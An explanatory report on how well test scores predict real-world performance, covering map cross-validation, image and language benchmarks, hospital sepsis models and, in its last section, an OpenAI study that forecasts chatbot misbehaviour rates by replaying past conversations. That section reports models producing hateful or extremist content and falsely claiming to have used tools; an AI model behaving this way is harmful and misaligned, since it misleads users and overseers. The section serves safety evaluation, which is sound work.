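de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, ran a larger simulation with maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe. They used about 5,000 points in each of five layouts, from a regular grid to tight clusters with large gaps, and drew 100 samples of each. Held-out regions gave estimates that were too harsh in almost every case. For the biomass map with large gaps they were slightly too kind, as in the last row of the table, because the gaps differed from every region that could be held out.

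De Bruin and colleagues also tried keeping the random folds but giving more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas. This was less biased than holding out regions as long as the sample had no large gaps, although a substantial bias remained when 90% of the points came from a tenth of the area's subdivisions. With large gaps, the estimates were far too optimistic because there were no results from the gaps to weight, as with the untested condition D.

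In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation with extra layouts. They tested a method that chooses folds so that the distances from test points to training points match those from the map's squares to the training points. Its estimates were reliable in every layout except one, where the model had to predict an entirely new region and all the forms of cross-validation were too optimistic. Linnenbrink et al. recommend reporting accuracy only for the part of the map that resembles the training data.

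The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wadoux and colleagues also found that random folds overestimate the accuracy of a model trained on clustered data, which is the kind of data Ploton and colleagues had. They still disagree about which accuracy to estimate. Holding out regions should not be the default for estimating the average accuracy of one map, but there is good reason to do it when the model will be used in an unsampled region.

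These simulations vary the spread of the data while keeping the number of points at 500 or about 5,000, and they compare each estimate with the true error of the same model. Random folds and held-out regions test the same points, each once, and differ only in how far those points are from the training data. The main limitation is that the "true" maps are smoothed estimates. De Bruin and colleagues note that models do better on such maps than on field measurements, but see no reason why this would change the direction of the biases.

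### Rebuilt image tests

Photographs have no complete map to compare against, so researchers can instead build a second test set using the same procedure as the first and check whether models get similar scores on both.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known tests of image recognition. They took new images from the same sources, used the same labelling instructions and matched the mix of categories as closely as they could. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

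Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. Sampling error can't explain the drop, since the new set had 10,000 images, which gives a 95% interval of at most ±1 point. Overfitting to the original test set was a more plausible explanation, because researchers had spent almost a decade choosing models by their scores on it. But overfitting should have made scores fall most for the newest models, which had gone through the most rounds of selection, and those models' scores fell the least.

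The drop therefore comes mostly from a difference between two test distributions that the researchers had tried to make identical. It suggests how large an unintended selection bias can be. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because nobody measured whether the new images covered more kinds of picture than the old ones. The new sets were also smaller, so size and composition changed together, but size had too little effect to matter here.

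### Scores fall, but the order often holds

Although every score fell, the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy, in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A 2-point lead on the old test grew to about 3.4 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 2.2 points on the new ImageNet images. The old scores were therefore usually enough to pick the better of two models, but they could have been badly misleading about whether a model would reach 80% accuracy on the new images.

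John Miller (2022), who is not the Miller who wrote the guide to error bars, looked for the same pattern in other tests in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He first built a new version of SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles, and again found no sign of overfitting to the original questions. On three other new sets, with passages from sources other than Wikipedia, scores dropped substantially but remained almost linearly related to scores on the original test. He and his co-workers then evaluated more than 100,000 models on more than 60 distribution shifts, most of them in image recognition. For most shifts, a straight line fitted the relation between scores before and after the shift well, across different model designs, training methods and amounts of training data. For some shifts the relation was weaker.

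An evaluator could fit such a line to the accuracies of a few models measured both on the test and in deployment, then use it to predict another model's deployment accuracy from its test score alone. But the slopes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ, so the line has to be estimated again for each new use, which requires some labelled deployment data.

The stability of rankings also depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Accuracies on the original ImageNet test ranged from 21% to 83%, and a modest shift will not put a 40% model ahead of an 80% one. The order was less stable near the top, where accuracies were closer. The model that had ranked first with 82.9% came third on the new images, and the one that had ranked fourth with 82.5% came first.

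### When the order does not hold

Some shifts reverse the ranking even of models whose performance clearly differs. In an experiment with handwritten digits in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), colour was a less reliable clue to the right answer in the new test than in the original data, and some training labels were wrong. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one, but when many were wrong, they did worse. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, but not when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

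The benchmarks behind the usual pattern may also be too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined standard tests of whether a model performs well on a new *domain*, meaning a different style or source of images. It reports that the domains within a benchmark are not well separated, and suggests that the initial training data of large models may have included similar images. It does not examine rankings directly, but if the new domain is close to the old one, a ranking of models that stays the same on both is little evidence about larger shifts.

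The evidence for language-model agents is thin and mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) reports on a 149-team contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again on hidden tasks. For planning tasks, the *rank correlation* between the two orders was 0.69 across 20 teams (1 means complete agreement and about 0 means no relationship), and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. Those 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so ties alone limited how well the leaderboard could predict the hidden order.

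For tasks the agents had to carry out, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to +0.45. This result is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction, and Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive. They also cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks, in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Their use of the ImageNet study as a case where rankings fell is less convincing, because accuracy fell in that study but the order was almost unchanged.

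### How much performance varies between languages

The earlier formulas for sampled conditions require the between-condition variance, which several recent studies have measured. The largest differences between conditions come from a multilingual test. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four language models the same set of reading questions in several languages. They drew five answers per question and resampled the questions to separate variation between languages from variation within a language. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

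| Model | Standard deviation between languages | Average standard deviation within a language |
|---|---|---|
| gemma2-9B | 5.05 | 1.21 |
| Clarus-7B | 8.92 | 0.89 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 11.03 | 0.73 |
| aya-expanse-8B | 12.01 | 1.47 |

These figures allow a direct comparison between adding questions and adding languages. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average score of aya-expanse-8B over a large population of languages, and can draw languages from it at random. Testing one language with the full set of questions gives a standard error of √(12.01² + 1.47²), or 12.1 points. Using ten times as many questions in that language would reduce the error only to 12.0. Dividing the original number of questions equally among ten languages would reduce it to 4.1.

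The calculation assumes that variation within a language shrinks in proportion to the number of questions, and that the tested languages are typical of the rest. The second assumption is doubtful because test builders usually choose languages for which they can find translators.

In the same data, whether a ranking carries over from one language to another depends on which models are compared. Clarus-7B and aya-expanse-8B are 21 to 33 points apart in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Greek and Hindi, and the same model leads in all six. Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B are 20 points apart in Hindi, but in German their order reverses and the gap is 6 points. The order of this second pair depends on which languages are in the test, and more questions per language would not settle it.

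### Repeated runs on the same problems

Language models can give a different answer each time, so evaluators often run every question several times. In this report's terms, each question is then a condition and each run is an example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra runs help. The study tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice website LeetCode, with two versions of the instructions. Each model attempted each problem five times with each version, for 15,840 runs in all.

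The intraclass correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. It is this high because, for about 80% of the problems, a model passed either all five runs or none. Repeating those problems adds almost no information.

Even unlimited runs can therefore reduce the variance of a score only by a limited factor, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. It equals one divided by the intraclass correlation, and its median was 1.34. The table shows the effect for a typical model as an equivalent number of problems run once each.

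| Test | Total runs | Equivalent number of problems run once |
|---|---|---|
| 99 problems, one run each | 99 | 99 |
| 99 problems, five runs each | 495 | 125 |
| 99 problems, unlimited runs | unlimited | 133 |
| 198 problems, one run each | 198 | 198 |

Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that varied most. Treating all 495 runs as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for a conclusion about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

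Running a model several times on each problem can still make sense when new problems are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate, by the same reasoning as for hospitals and images, that five runs per problem are best if writing and checking a new problem costs as much as about 88 runs. Two or three runs per problem are enough to estimate the intraclass correlation.

Every model attempted every problem the same number of times, so the design separates the effect of adding problems from that of adding runs. But all the problems are short Python exercises from one website, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between kinds of programming. Zhou and colleagues also used a setting that makes answers less random than is common in such tests. Repeated runs would be more useful if the answers were more random.

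### Tasks from many scientific domains

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, has a wider range of tasks, with 80 simulated systems from 20 domains, including ecology, mechanics and chemical kinetics. An agent buys experiments on a system within a budget and proposes equations for it. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models each solved between 17 and 24, and their scores were too close to rank them.

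Each domain has four systems on average, so the effective sample size is between 20 and 80. If results within a domain were unrelated, the standard error of GPT 6 Astra's 60% would be 5.5 points. If a model always solved either all of a domain's systems or none, it would be 11 points. Adding a domain to such a benchmark also adds systems, so a small and a large version would differ in both diversity and size.

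Unsatz also varies the conditions within each task. Ji and colleagues score the proposed equations on hidden experiments of up to three kinds: starting values outside the ordinary range, interventions on the system, and much longer runs. The score is the error on the worst kind, so nobody has to decide how common each kind is.

A narrower test would have missed one agent's failure. The agent, running the model DeepSeek, revised its equations for an ecological system until their error on the eight experiments it had bought was 76% lower than in its first attempt. The revised equations diverged completely on a hidden experiment that started from larger populations than the agent could set up.

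### Splitting twelve benchmarks in half

Companies and researchers often rank language models by their average score over a group of benchmarks. To test whether another group would give the same winner, Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, took 12 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following. Wang divided them at random into two halves of six, treating one half as visible and the other as held out. In 92% of 500 such splits, the best model on one half was not the best on the other. On average, 2.83 of the top five models differed between the halves.

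Wang explains this with a geometric theory. Each model has a profile in a space of many abilities, and a benchmark measures the profile from one direction, as an X-ray gives a flat image of a solid body. Models with very different profiles can therefore have the same scores. Wang uses the number of benchmarks and the correlations between them to calculate how far apart two profiles with the same scores could be.

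For the 12 benchmarks, this distance is 27.6 standardised units. But by Wang's figures, no model in the group lies more than 7.3 units from the average, so no two models can be more than 14.6 units apart. Taken literally, a limit of 27.6 units would therefore mean that the benchmarks cannot distinguish the best model in the group from the worst. The limits for the other two leaderboards Wang analysed are also larger than the greatest possible distance between two models.

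A much simpler explanation fits the results. Suppose *k* leading models are equally good overall, and chance determines how they rank on each six-benchmark half, independently of the other half. The top model then differs between the halves with probability 1 − 1/*k*, and the expected number of changes in the top five is 5 − 25/*k*.

| Equally good contenders | Winner changes | Changes in the top five |
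|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 12 | 92% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 95% | 3.8 |
| Wang's result | 92% | 2.8 |

Choosing the winner at random from about 12 models reproduces both of Wang's numbers. The splits therefore don't specifically support the geometry, since a group of closely matched models whose strengths differ between benchmarks would be enough to produce them. This doesn't prove that the 12 models are equally good, because other patterns could give the same figures.

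Here, the top two of the 148 models in the upper half of the ranking were 0.072 units apart. If the difference between two such models varied by half a unit from one benchmark to the next, its average over six benchmarks would have a standard error of 0.2 units, almost three times the gap. The runner-up would score higher than the top model on a given set of six benchmarks more than a third of the time, and many other models could also come first. Wang's recommendation to report groups of indistinguishable models instead of a single winner follows just as well from this ordinary sampling error.

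Wang's measure of *effective dimensionality* is useful without the rest of the theory. It summarises how much a set of benchmarks overlaps:

effective dimensionality = *k*² / (sum of the squared correlations between all pairs, counting each benchmark with itself)

Here *k* is the number of benchmarks. The result is *k* if the benchmarks are all uncorrelated and 1 if they all rank models identically. It was 4.8 for the 12 benchmarks and the 148 stronger models. It was 5.7 among the stronger models in a second collection of 31 benchmarks, which also covered agents, images and writing. The comparison is rough because the two collections tested different models, but it suggests that a much longer list of benchmarks may add little variety.

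The split-half experiment changes which benchmarks are included while keeping their number at six. The number of questions can still change, because the benchmarks differ in length. The result shows how unstable first place is among close competitors. Because neither half is a deployment distribution, it can't show which half's top-ranked model, if either, would do best in use.

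## Evidence from prediction models used in many hospitals

A hospital that runs a prediction model later learns which of its patients fell ill, so researchers can check how well the model performed in deployment. Most benchmarks have no deployment results to compare their scores with. When many hospitals run the same model, researchers can also treat each hospital as a separate condition and measure how much performance varies between them.

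### How researchers score a model that ranks patients

A sepsis model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Studies usually summarise such a model's performance by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

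Suppose two patients with sepsis score 30 and 60, and three without it score 10, 40 and 50. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare hospitals that send alerts at different scores.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

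Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for hospitals, developed the Epic Sepsis Model, the earlier example of a model that critics faulted for generalizing poorly. The company's data covered more than 400,000 hospital visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's first version. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

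*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined that result with a second Michigan study and Lyons and colleagues' 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network.

| Site | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 study | 38,455 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024 study | 77,582 | 4.9% | 0.62 |
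| Hospital A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| Hospital B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| Hospital C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| Hospital D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| Hospital E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| Hospital F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| Hospital G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| Hospital H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| Hospital I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

Across all 922,754 encounters, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% CI 0.61 to 0.70). Every site's AUROC was below Epic's range.

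Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. For an AUROC of 0.65, a standard approximation gives

standard error ≈ √(0.09/*n*₁ + 0.06/*n*₀)

where *n*₁ is the number of encounters with sepsis and *n*₀ the number without. About 74,000 of the encounters involved sepsis, so if they were all independent draws from one population, the 95% interval would be ±0.002. Even at Hospital I, which had the fewest sepsis cases, it would be about ±0.015.

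The pooled interval is some 20 times wider than ±0.002 because it allows for differences between sites. Patel and colleagues measure these differences with *I²*, the share of the variation in site scores that comes from real differences between sites and not from sampling error:

*I²* = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance)

Here *I²* is 99.7%. *I²* depends on the number of patients at each site as well as the size of the differences between sites, so a high value doesn't show that the differences are large. With only 500 encounters per site, the same hospitals would have an *I²* of about 62%.

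The standard deviation of the 11 AUROCs, 0.063, is more informative, and almost all of it reflects real variation. Applying the earlier prediction interval formula to the log-odds of these AUROCs gives a range of 0.50 to 0.78 for a new hospital. For a hospital buying the model, the ranking could therefore have been anywhere from no better than chance to fairly useful.

The same spread can be used to check whether Epic was lucky in its choice of sites. If three hospitals were drawn at random from the same population as those in the table, their average AUROC would fall between 0.56 and 0.73 about 95% of the time. Epic's range starts at 0.76, and its figures came from three whole health systems, whose average should vary even less. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and something probably made Epic's tests systematically easier.

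The interval of 0.50 to 0.78 is too narrow to represent hospitals in general. Nine of the 11 sites belong to one network and the other two are the same medical centre, so the table may miss much of the variation between unrelated hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the first version silently alongside its successor at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Their test included people who visited only the emergency department, whereas the studies in the table covered inpatient admissions.

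The nine-hospital study looked for a cause of the variation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across the nine hospitals but only −0.21 without Hospitals A and B, so those two account for most of the pattern.

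Those two hospitals also supply 36% of the encounters in the table. The average AUROC is 0.63 when hospitals are weighted by their number of encounters, compared with 0.65 when they count equally. The weighted average is closer to performance for a typical patient, while the unweighted average is closer to performance at a typical hospital.

### Other explanations for the gap

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but defines the onset and timing of sepsis differently than the Michigan team does. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

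Changing the definition of sepsis can change the AUROC substantially. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85 with a definition for public-health surveillance, 0.89 with one common in research and 0.94 with one for hospital quality reports. The difference of 0.09 is more than half the gap between the midpoint of Epic's original range and the pooled 0.65. Dutta and colleagues did not test billing codes or version 1, so the comparison shows only that the definition could account for much of the gap.

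Measured performance also depends on when the scores are taken. Version 1 used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun treatment. Such a score ranks patients well but gives doctors no early warning. Doctors order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only version 2 scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off did not lower it. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, a cut-off at the lactate order lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02. The two teams applied the cut-off differently, so the size of this effect remains uncertain.

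Studies also differ in what they count as a prediction. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 when they counted each encounter once, and 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

Alerts can even change which patients count as having sepsis. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the research definition uses those orders to identify suspected infection. More flagged patients then meet the definition, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the hospitals introduced version 2.

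Developers also have a commercial reason to publish favourable results. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's figures with outside tests for five of its models:

| Model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
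| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure is higher every time, which fits the earlier argument that testing on easily available data usually overestimates a model's performance. But Epic's figure for the deterioration model also came from three sites, and it was only 0.01 too high. The outside tests can be narrow as well. For the mortality model, two of the three covered only cancer patients and gave 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered older adults in general and gave 0.82. Epic's incentives would tend to widen the gap between its figures and the outside ones, but publication bias may narrow it, because hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them.

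None of these explanations accounts for the differences in performance between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues studied all nine hospitals in a single project, and the AUROC still ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The evidence that performance varied between hospitals is therefore stronger than the evidence that narrow testing caused Epic's overestimate.

### Version 2 and its alert thresholds

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each customer can *fine-tune*, or adjust using its own past records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the health systems, they found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

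| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median length of stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four systems. Epic's figures for version 2 were, if anything, slightly low, since the four AUROCs average 0.87. Epic's range still understated the variation, because two of the four results were above it and one was just below it. A prediction interval from these four values is wide, from 0.62 to 0.97, partly because there are only four sites.

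The thresholds varied much more than the AUROCs. Suppose, for example, that five patients with sepsis score 8, 12, 14, 20 and 30 at one hospital, and that a second hospital has the same scores but doubled, for patients with and without sepsis. Doubling the scores doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC is the same. But to catch three of the five cases, the first hospital needs a threshold of 14 and the second needs 28. The first hospital would catch only one case with a threshold of 28, and the second would catch all five with a threshold of 14 but send alerts for many more patients without sepsis.

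Michigan and Oregon had similar AUROCs, but Oregon's threshold was about twice Michigan's. Separate fine-tuning may have put the scores on different scales, though Wong and colleagues could not check this because they had no results for the model before fine-tuning. A related problem appears in Epic's mortality model, where a threshold of 45 caught 63% of deaths among patients with advanced cancer and 23% among older adults in general, according to Patel and colleagues.

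Fine-tuning also adds random variation that the usual error bars leave out. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that the confidence interval in a validation study is calculated as if the model were fixed, although a different sample of training patients would have produced a somewhat different model. In their example, this variation in the model accounted for 12% of the variance in one measure of overall error and 78% of the variance in the *calibration slope*, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme. The risk levels that determine alerts can therefore be unstable even when a ranking is stable.

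The AUROC also depends on which patients the test includes. Under the research definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis, compared with 10% of admissions from the emergency department. Many of the patient pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC therefore compare a very sick patient with someone who soon went home, and such pairs are easy to rank correctly. Because an AUROC is not an average over patients, the earlier formula for selection bias does not apply to it directly. The overall value can be higher than the values for most groups.

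This may explain some of the differences in the table above. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs and a median stay of about five hours. Wong and colleagues give two related reasons: sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital, and specialist centres have more complex patients. By contrast, Dutta and colleagues found similar AUROCs in academic hospitals (0.88), community hospitals (0.90) and small rural hospitals (0.89). For this model, the type of visit may be a more useful condition than the type of hospital.

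### Different patients or different outcomes

A model may do worse in a new hospital because the mix of patients is different or because of concept shift. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate these two causes. They used records of 10,693 people who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on the one left out.

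They measured performance by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better. Unlike the AUROC, a hospital's Brier score is the weighted average of the scores for its patient groups, so the earlier weighting formulas apply.

For four of the five hospitals, the model did worse on the left-out hospital's patients than on held-back patients from the other four. Azizmalayeri and colleagues then weighted the left-out hospital's patients to match the patient mix in the development data. If differences in patient mix alone caused the gap in performance, this weighting should remove it. The gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but much of it remained at Hospital 5.

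Hospital 5 had the lowest death rate of the five, 2.7%, which tends to lower the Brier score. Its remaining gap may therefore reflect a real difference in how outcomes arise. This is consistent with its doctors inserting the catheter through the leg in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals. But only about 45 of its 1,672 patients died, so the gap could also be due to chance. Matching, like any weighting, also does not remove unrecorded differences.

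To find where the errors occurred, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs them. A poor reconstruction means the patient is unlike those in the network's training data. In every hospital, prediction errors were markedly larger for such patients. At Hospital 4, errors rose gradually as patients became less similar to the training data, then sharply among the most unusual tenth. A hospital with few unusual patients could use the prediction model and withhold its predictions for them, but a hospital with many would need to adapt the model.

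These results favour weighting more than those of Jin and colleagues, who found that weighting often failed to explain differences between research sites. The Dutch hospitals enter their data under shared definitions and have little room to disagree about whether a patient died within 30 days, whereas sepsis models have neither advantage.

Treatment policy is a common reason why similar records lead to different outcomes. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases from three continents. They give the example of vasopressors, which should raise blood pressure everywhere. The drugs' statistical link with death, however, depends on how sick patients must be before doctors prescribe them. A model that uses the prescription as a warning sign can fail where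 doctors prescribe more freely. Londschien and colleagues also list differences in equipment, patient selection and which measurements a hospital records.

### Averages over many models

Reviews that pool different models also estimate average performance precisely but leave performance in a new study uncertain. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval was much wider, from 0.660 to 0.983, and its lower end is close to the pooled result for Epic's first model.

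The average of 0.913 probably overestimates performance in new hospitals. Most of the studies tested a model on patients from the same source as its training data, and when a study had several models, Lee and colleagues often used the best one. Many studies also used the same public databases. Keeping one study per database left 22 studies and hardly changed the result, with an average of 0.923 and a prediction interval of 0.683 to 0.985. Both intervals include variation between models as well as between hospitals, so they are not estimates of how much one model's performance would vary between hospitals.

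In a larger review, *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) pooled 451 studies of models for brain and spine surgery and found an average of 0.86. The confidence interval was very narrow, from 0.85 to 0.86, but the prediction interval ran from 0.68 to 0.94. The average was also 0.86 among the 241 studies that tested a model on data from another place or a later period. This is only weak evidence against the idea that outside tests always give lower scores, because the comparison is between different models, and researchers may choose their best ones for outside testing.

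### How many medical devices are tested at several sites

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of its decision for most medical devices it authorises. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 summaries for AI devices authorised up to July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that mentioned *prospective* testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data, stayed near 10%.

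In a check against human readers, 15% of the summaries that the language model labelled as multi-site were not multi-site, and 3% of the other summaries were. At those rates, a reported multi-site share of 50% corresponds to a true share of about 44%. The summaries are also incomplete, so a device whose summary mentions one site may have been tested at several.

A device tested at more than one site may have been tested at only two. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 127 (18%) reported site locations, and among those the median number of sites was four. If a device's AUROC varied between hospitals as much as that of Epic's first sepsis model, a test at four randomly chosen sites would estimate its average AUROC across hospitals with a 95% confidence interval of about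 ±0.10, even with unlimited patients at each site.

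## Evidence from language models in public use

A company that runs a chatbot can draw a test set from what people asked its earlier models, run a new model on it before release, and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). They used a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave, and compared these forecasts with others based on prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had failed on them.

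### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions and have another language model grade every reply. The share of replies it flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
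5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a recipe, then for a joke about a neighbour. If the second message is drawn, the new model receives the recipe request, the old model's answer and the request for a joke. It writes its own joke, and the grader checks only that reply.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about using a tool. Both the forecasts and the later checks exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Both also depend on the same grader, so if it missed half of all cases before and after release, the forecasts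 would still look accurate.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most convincing because the team fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The team registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026 and a revised set on April 20, a day before any member looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Whether each rate rose or fell

The selected prompts covered nine categories of disallowed content. With three new models, that gives 27 changes in rate to predict. The table shows how many times each method correctly predicted the direction of the change.

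| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Selected prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For small changes, both methods did little better than chance. For large changes, the simulation did clearly better. It was right in all seven cases that the selected prompts got right, and in five more that they got wrong. If the methods were equally good and those five cases were independent, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five favouring the simulation. But they are not independent, since three concern extremist content and two concern help with violent crime.

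In the three extremism cases, no model had failed on any of the selected prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. Without those cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the selected prompts score 7 out of 10. The ties still show a weakness of the selected prompts. The rate of extremist content in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a test on which both models score perfectly can't detect such a rise.

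### Turning selected prompts into rates

Failure rates on selected prompts are far too high to serve as forecasts. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts about hateful content, or 5,700 per 100,000, while the rate in use was 39 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues therefore converted them. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on selected prompts) + β

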